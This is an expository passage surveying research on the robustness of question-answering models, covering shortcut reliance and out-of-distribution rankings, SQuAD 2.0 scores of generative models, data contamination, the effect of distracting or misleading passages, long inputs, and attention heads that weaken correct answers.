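Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested whether needing fewer training examples makes a model more robust. They trained BERT models of five sizes, and RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, on subsets of the training data of different sizes. Larger models and more pretraining both reduced the number of examples needed to reach a given in-distribution score. In extractive question answering, neither changed average out-of-distribution performance when models with the same in-distribution score were compared. More pretraining did help on BioASQ, a set of biomedical abstracts, so a model can improve on one kind of text without improving on average.

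### Comparing OOD scores with shortcut use

Effective robustness measures how much of a score carries over, but not how the model finds its answers. Štefánik and colleagues tested whether OOD scores also show which models rely on shortcuts. They ranked their ten SQuAD-trained models by EM on each of five other datasets, then compared each ranking with one that ordered the same models from least to most reliant on shortcuts, averaged over five shortcuts.

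To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs of models. Ten models make 45 pairs. A pair agrees if the same model comes first in both rankings and conflicts if the order is reversed. The correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{conflicting pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For TriviaQA, 40 pairs agree, 4 conflict and one is tied, so $\tau = 36/45 = 0.80$, or 0.81 after correcting for the tie. For Natural Questions, 24 agree and 20 conflict, which gives 0.09. Performance on Natural Questions is therefore barely better than chance at predicting which of two models relies less on shortcuts.

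The table gives the correlations and the number of conflicting pairs, counted from the published ranks. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured how far its accuracy on SQuAD questions fell when shortcuts failed.

| Dataset | Correlation when used as a test | Conflicting pairs | Average drop when used for training |
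|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 4 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 5 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 5 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD validation set | 0.70 | 6 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 20 | 3.2% |

SearchQA and Natural Questions were much worse indicators of shortcut use than SQuAD's own validation set. Averaging the models' scores over all five OOD datasets gave 0.76, no better than using AdversarialQA alone, so adding more test sets doesn't necessarily help if some of them are poor indicators.

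The paper's summary table gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, but its chart gives 0.81 and 0.76. Recalculating from the published ranks gives the chart's values, so those are probably correct.

Even when the correlation is high, the top-ranked model may not be the right choice. T5-large ranked first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 4.7% when shortcuts failed, compared with 3.6% for ELECTRA-large, the model least reliant on shortcuts.

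Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of the passages explains the poor results. SearchQA passages contain markers between snippets, and Natural Questions passages contain references within the text, so scores on these datasets may mostly measure how well a model handles these markers and references. The scores of XLM-R-large, a multilingual model, fit this idea. It ranked fifth at avoiding shortcuts but last on Natural Questions, where its EM of 44.1 was below even BERT-base's 45.9.

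### How datasets share shortcuts

Out-of-distribution scores can also fail to reveal shortcut use because datasets share shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues point out that a model relying on a shared shortcut may score higher on the new dataset than one that relies on it less, although a misleading sentence would fool the first model more easily.

*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* supports this with tests of five BERT models trained on different datasets. When a question shared more words with the passage, more of the models were right if it was answerable and fewer if it was unanswerable. All five seem to have learned to treat shared words as a sign that the passage contains the answer.

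Average accuracy can also rise while a shortcut does more harm on some examples. Suppose a shortcut works on 90% of the examples in a new test set. If a model relies on it more, its accuracy might rise from 80% to 84% on those examples and fall from 60% to 40% on the other 10%. Overall accuracy would still rise, from 78% to 79.6%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the close relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy can result from this kind of averaging.

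TriviaQA gave the best ranking of models as a test set, but when shortcuts failed, the accuracy of a model trained on it fell almost five times as much as that of the SQuAD-trained model. Štefánik and colleagues looked at dataset size, passage length and format, and found no feature that reliably explained which datasets were bad for training. Distant supervision is one possible cause, because labels that mark the wrong place in a passage may teach a model to pick likely names without evidence. In testing, a wrong location does not affect the score, because EM compares only the answer text.

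The drop is given as a percentage of the model's accuracy on SQuAD, which may also exaggerate the difference. A model trained on trivia probably starts from a lower score there, and a gap of 8 points is a 10% drop from 80 but a 20% drop from 40.

Ten models is a small sample for ranking test sets. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would often have a correlation of 0.25 by chance, and TriviaQA's advantage over SQuAD's own validation set depends on how just two pairs of models are ordered. The contrast with Natural Questions is much more secure. The study also covers only known shortcuts, so a model could rank well while relying on an unknown one. The researchers measured shortcut use on the SQuAD validation set, so SQuAD's correlation of 0.70 may be partly due to using the same questions twice.

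In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether robustness on one dataset predicts robustness on another in natural language inference, using OPT and OLMo2 models. At many points during fine-tuning, they measured how far each OOD score was above or below the value predicted from the in-distribution score, a measure similar to effective robustness. They then correlated these differences between pairs of test sets. Some pairs had a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, with no clear pattern by model size or training data. They limited the study to inference because they saw a lack of dedicated OOD test sets for other tasks, but the 15 question-answering test sets that Awadalla and colleagues assembled would allow a similar experiment.

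## Models that generate the answer from a passage

A large language model such as GPT or Claude receives the passage and the question as a prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike a span-prediction model, it can use words that the passage doesn't contain, write that the passage has no answer, or answer from its training instead of the passage. By 2026 the best of these models scored about as well on SQuAD 2.0 as the crowdworkers had, without fine-tuning for it. Misleading text can still lower their accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half, depending on the text and the model.

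### What changes when a model writes its answer

A span-prediction model divides its probability among positions in the passage. A generative model divides it among all the tokens in its vocabulary, once for each token it writes. For a passage $p$ and a question $q$, the probability of an answer made up of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ is

$$P(y \mid p, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, p, q)$$

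A generative model conditions each token on the ones before it, so it avoids the error of choosing the start and end of a span independently. After writing "Denver", it will probably continue with "Broncos" and not run on to "Panthers". It can also count, answer yes or no, or combine words from different sentences.

A generative model doesn't have to take its answer from the passage. It can still pick a wrong candidate that resembles the right one, as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 did in the Goldman Sachs example from Wu and colleagues. It can also answer correctly from memory, for example when asked which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50 (the Denver Broncos). Only an edited passage that names another team would show whether the model had used the text.

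Generative models can answer many questions from memory. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), GPT-4o answered 78% to 82% of questions correctly with no context, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 72% to 88%.

Asking a model is not a reliable way to find out whether it needs the passage. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, removed the passages from 1,000 SQuAD questions and asked leading models whether they could still answer. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard, but when only one of two models was confident, its confidence barely helped predict which would do better.

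### Scores on SQuAD 2.0

*SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested five generative models on 10,000 of the 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 development questions, about half of them unanswerable. All five received the same prompt, which was written by a program called GEPA and had beaten three human-written prompts in a pilot. The models had to return an answer, or empty square brackets if the passage didn't contain one.

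| Model, without fine-tuning | EM | Unanswerable questions it answered | Answerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 11.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4 | 28.9% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.3 | 39.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 51.1% | 2.1% |

The two leading models come close to the crowdworkers' 86.8 EM, although the crowdworkers were scored on a different set of questions, the hidden test set. The open models score much lower, mainly because they answer when they should abstain. About three quarters of Claude's lead over Llama 3 8B comes from unanswerable questions. A program that always abstained would score 50.1, only about seven points below Llama 3 8B. Sekharan and colleagues also quote a 2023 result of 18.1 EM for ChatGPT on SQuAD 2.0, which the original researchers attributed to its answering unanswerable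 questions.

Some of the leading models' apparent errors may be correct answers. Sekharan and colleagues showed another language model, gpt-6-luna, the passage, the question and the answer, but not the SQuAD label. It accepted just over 90% of the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to questions labelled unanswerable. If it was right, Claude found answers to 7.7% of these questions and Gemini to 10.3%. These rates are compatible with the 7% error rate in Rajpurkar and colleagues' hand-checked sample. But the passages contain plausible wrong answers, which could have misled the judging model too, and no person checked its decisions.

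Fine-tuning on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 training examples raised the open models' scores to 90.9 for Llama 3 8B, 94.2 for Llama 3.3 70B and 87.5 for gpt-oss-20b. Both Llama models exactly matched a reference answer on about 94% of the answerable questions. That is higher than the 90.6 EM of the best SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard entry listed earlier, even though models never need to abstain on that test. The models may have learned the annotators' habits very well, or they may have seen some of the questions before. Sekharan and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models on other datasets, so the gains have only been shown in-distribution. Earlier experiments found that such gains often carry over only partly.

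### Test data seen in training

SQuAD's development questions and answers are public, and language models are trained on text collected from across the web. If that text includes the test material, a problem called data contamination, a high score may reflect memorization rather than reading comprehension. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that contamination can happen in pretraining, in fine-tuning or after a model's release. Sekharan and colleagues kept the development questions out of their own fine-tuning data, but they do not report checking the models' pretraining data.

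Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched 46 terabytes of internet text for the contents of 24 benchmarks. They cut each test entry into overlapping strings $s$ of 50 characters and computed the share that occurred somewhere in the collection:

$$\eta = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}[\text{count}(s) > 0]$$

They call an entry "dirty" if this share is at least 80%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "clean" below 20%. They report contamination of up to 40% for SQuAD, depending on the collection.

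Xu and colleagues' figure for reading comprehension datasets comes from searching for the passages, not the questions or answers. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which other websites often copy, so a match means that a model may have seen the passage but not necessarily the answers. Searching for exact strings also misses altered copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports experiments showing that masked or otherwise altered copies of test items can improve scores almost as much as exact ones. It also cites a translation study in which larger models were more sensitive to contamination, so a larger model's higher score doesn't always mean it reads better.

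Contamination can make a model look more robust as well as more accurate. AddSent keeps SQuAD's questions and answers, so a model that has memorized that Tesla moved to Prague in 1880 can answer correctly without comparing the original sentence with the added one about Chicago. A good AddSent score from a recent generative model would therefore be hard to interpret. AddSent scores are also hard to find for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, which researchers have mostly tested with other kinds of added text.

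Questions about facts newer than a model's training data are a cleaner test of reading, because the model can't have memorised the answers and has to find them in the text or guess. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automatically builds these questions from updated facts, such as which sports team Lionel Messi belongs to, and supplies a Wikipedia article that contains the answer. It can also add distracting documents.

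### Four kinds of added text

Added text can support the right answer, contradict it, discuss a related subject or have nothing to do with the question. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, illustrate the differences by placing a sentence before the unfinished statement "The capital of Germany is" and measuring the change in the model's pre-softmax score for "Berlin".

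| Kind of text | Example | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Contradicting | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Unrelated, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Unrelated, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |

If the other words' scores stayed the same, lowering the score of "Berlin" by 2.3 would divide its odds against any one of them by about ten.

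The related sentence about France helps because the model has already learned the answer, and the sentence shows what kind of word should come next. In a reading test, the model has to take the answer from the passage, so a related sentence can hurt if it contains a competing candidate. "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" also shows that the answer should be a city, but Chicago is the wrong one.

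When a passage contradicts known facts, the right answer depends on the task. If a passage says that Germany's capital is Munich, a strict reading test should accept "Munich", but someone who wants a fact needs "Berlin". Jia and Liang avoided this problem by having people reject added sentences that contradicted the correct answer.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on health questions, where the goal is to give the medically correct answer. The researchers gave the models documents that experts had labelled helpful or harmful, along with documents that other models had written to spread false claims. The false documents substantially reduced agreement with the correct answers, but models stayed much more accurate when the context also included helpful evidence. They resisted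 misinformation about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation, which the researchers think may be a result of safety training. Some of that resistance would count as failure on a reading test that requires answers to follow the passage.

### Results on large and commercial models

*Lost in the Noise* compared unrelated text with misleading text written to resemble the question. The unrelated text consisted of documents from another dataset and chats from a collection of real conversations. A language model wrote the misleading texts, which the researchers call hard negatives, after seeing each question. The table gives scores on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

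| Model | No added text | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, lost about two points with unrelated text but 50 with misleading text. The two large open models lost between 8 and 21 points in every condition. Results also varied by dataset. On SealQA, another set of questions with supplied documents, Gemini lost less than two points with misleading text. The researchers filtered out added texts that helped with the question, but they don't describe a check like Jia and Liang's for texts that contradict the answer. Some of Gemini's errors may therefore come from relying on a false statement rather than from confusing two subjects.

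*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested GPT-4 on 250 multi-step questions, using fake paragraphs that looked plausible. F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs, and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

Real documents on a similar topic do much less damage. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 questions about long documents, adding two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. The added documents were either topical, meaning they resembled the source but didn't contain the answer, or random, meaning they were topical documents chosen for other questions. The two groups therefore had similar lengths. Models were prompted to answer "Using ONLY their content" and to reply "Not answerable" if the documents had no answer. Another language model marked the responses.

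| Added documents | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Two topical | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Four topical | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

gpt-5-mini scores three to four points lower with topical documents than with random ones (8 and 11 questions out of 270). The difference is statistically significant when the results for two and four added documents are combined ($p = 0.016$). Gemini shows no clear pattern, and Grok's score falls noticeably only with four added documents. Luo and colleagues ran each test once, and the topical sets were still somewhat longer than the random ones (by about 11% with two documents and 6% with four, in median characters). They reasonably treat the result as showing the direction of the effect, not its precise size.

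The contrast with *Lost in the Noise* suggests that sharing a topic isn't enough to mislead a strong model. MUDDLE's added documents were written for other purposes, so few are likely to contain a convincing answer to the question. A text written to mislead probably will contain one, much as AddSent's sentences do.

### More text around the same answer

Long inputs can also make the answer harder to find, even when the added text isn't misleading. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini on 200 questions each from SQuAD and HotpotQA. They kept up to 256 tokens of text containing the answer and put unrelated passages from the same dataset before it, excluding any that contained the answer string. The scores are exact match (EM).

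| Model and dataset | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 6.5 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 | 2.5 |
| gpt-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 24.5 |

The drop for gpt-4.1-mini on SQuAD is a net loss of five questions, which could easily be chance. In the paper's scores, the loss on HotpotQA is about four times as large as on SQuAD for gpt-4.1 and ten times as large for gpt-4.1-mini, although the abstract describes it as nearly twice as large.

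Dhara and Sheth attribute the difference to the need to combine facts, but their test design may also have contributed. A HotpotQA question usually needs two passages, and a 256-token window around the answer may leave one of them out. A model given so little text could still guess from the few names in it. Each added passage supplies more names, so part of the drop may come from harder guessing rather than worse reading.

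Much longer inputs don't always reduce accuracy. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested questions about graphs, or networks of linked facts, hidden in unrelated text. As inputs grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The type of filler, such as essays, code or Wikipedia articles, had no obvious effect. These questions don't resemble SQuAD's, but the results are evidence against the claim that unrelated text always hurts leading models.

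### Results on small open models

For a closer look at misleading passages, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly each one tempts a model to answer. They gave a model a question $q$ with a passage $p$ that didn't contain the answer and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" in such cases. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to do so:

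$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Some passages came from a search engine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others, which discussed a related topic, described a hypothetical situation, stated a wrong answer and denied it, or presented a wrong answer as uncertain. Of the passages Claude wrote, those that presented a wrong answer as uncertain were the most distracting on average, and those on a related topic were the least. Passages that misled one model tended to mislead the others, as was also true of AddSent's sentences.

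Amiraz and colleagues then paired a distracting passage with one that contained the answer, using Natural Questions. They called a distracting passage weak if its distracting effect was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. They counted a response as correct if it included the reference answer.

| Model | Correct passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
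| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

Across all seven models tested, hard distractors cost 6 to 11 points. Size helped only a little, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama still lost 5.9.

In one example, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor describes the belief that the song is from *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception. Falcon 3 3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" despite the words that ruled it out. Span-prediction models made the same kind of error with "almost" and "not".

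Better search can make wrong passages more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues found that the wrong passages a search system ranked highest were also the most distracting, and that adding a second ranking step made the top-ranked wrong passages even more distracting. This is presumably because the search system and the model both respond to the same resemblance between question and passage.

Small models are also worse at combining facts when a distractor is present. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) tested Flan-T5-XL on MuSiQue and found that one distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on questions needing two facts, and by about 14% on those needing three or four. The model also scored slightly higher when relevant passages were at the end of the input (63.6 F1) than when they were in the middle (61.3). Dhara and Sheth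 always put the answer near the end, so their tests may slightly understate the effect of added text.

Training on hard distractors can help, but the benefit depends on what counts as a correct answer. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of correct and highly distracting passages. Its accuracy on TriviaQA questions rose from 39.8% to 68.9% when the passages lacked the answer, but only from 86.4% to 87.0% when a passage contained it. The main improvement was therefore in answering from memory despite distractors. That is useful in a general assistant, but these answers would be wrong under SQuAD 2.0's scoring because the passage doesn't support them.

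### How unrelated text can weaken the right answer

Kukreja and colleagues studied the internals of models to learn why a sentence about computers makes "Berlin" less likely. Each self-attention layer has several attention heads, which use separate attention weights to collect information from earlier positions. At the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token, each head adds a vector that can raise or lower the score of "Berlin".

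The researchers searched for heads that attended to the unrelated text and also contributed less to the right answer when that text was present. Over $N$ examples, the score for head $h$ is

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)}\,\max\big(0,\; D_h^{(i,\text{without})} - D_h^{(i,\text{with})}\big)$$

where $a_h^{(i)}$ is the head's total attention to the added text and $D_h^{(i)}$ is its direct contribution to the score of the correct answer, without or with that text. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

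They then split each head's output into a part $P_h$ from the added text and a part $U_h$ from everything else. $P_h$ promoted words connected with the added text, such as "Computers", but had almost no direct effect on the right answer, "Berlin". "Berlin" lost support mainly because $U_h$ became weaker. Attention weights sum to one, so attention to the sentence about computers leaves less for the question about Germany.

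Masking stops a head from attending to the added text at the last position and redistributes its attention over the rest. If the head's inputs stay fixed, its output changes from $P_h + U_h$ to

$$\frac{U_h}{1-a_h}$$

A head that gave 40% of its attention to the added text would therefore lose $P_h$, while $U_h$ would grow by a factor of about 1.67.

Kukreja and colleagues masked about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, in each of four open models with about seven or eight billion parameters. They chose the heads once and excluded those that also help retrieve useful evidence. Masking recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to added text in four tasks. Masking twenty heads, including some that also read useful evidence, recovered only 30.5%.

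The evidence for reading comprehension is less direct. The researchers used factual-recall prompts, such as the one about Germany, to identify the heads, and prompts that require keeping track of names for further circuit analysis. The model can safely ignore the added text in factual recall because it answers from memory. In a reading test, the answer is in the supplied text, so a mask that blocks too much of that text could hide what the model needs to answer.

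Two of the four tasks involve reading passages. Masking the heads recovered 63.3% of the loss on PubMedQA, which asks about medical abstracts, and 48.5% on HotpotQA, the lowest of the four. The same heads therefore seem to matter when a model reads a passage, but they account for only part of the problem. All the models were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and larger models or chat models may not work the same way. The head analysis used unrelated text with no competing answer, so it explains how "Computers are useful" can weaken "Berlin" better than it explains why a model would choose Chicago over Prague.
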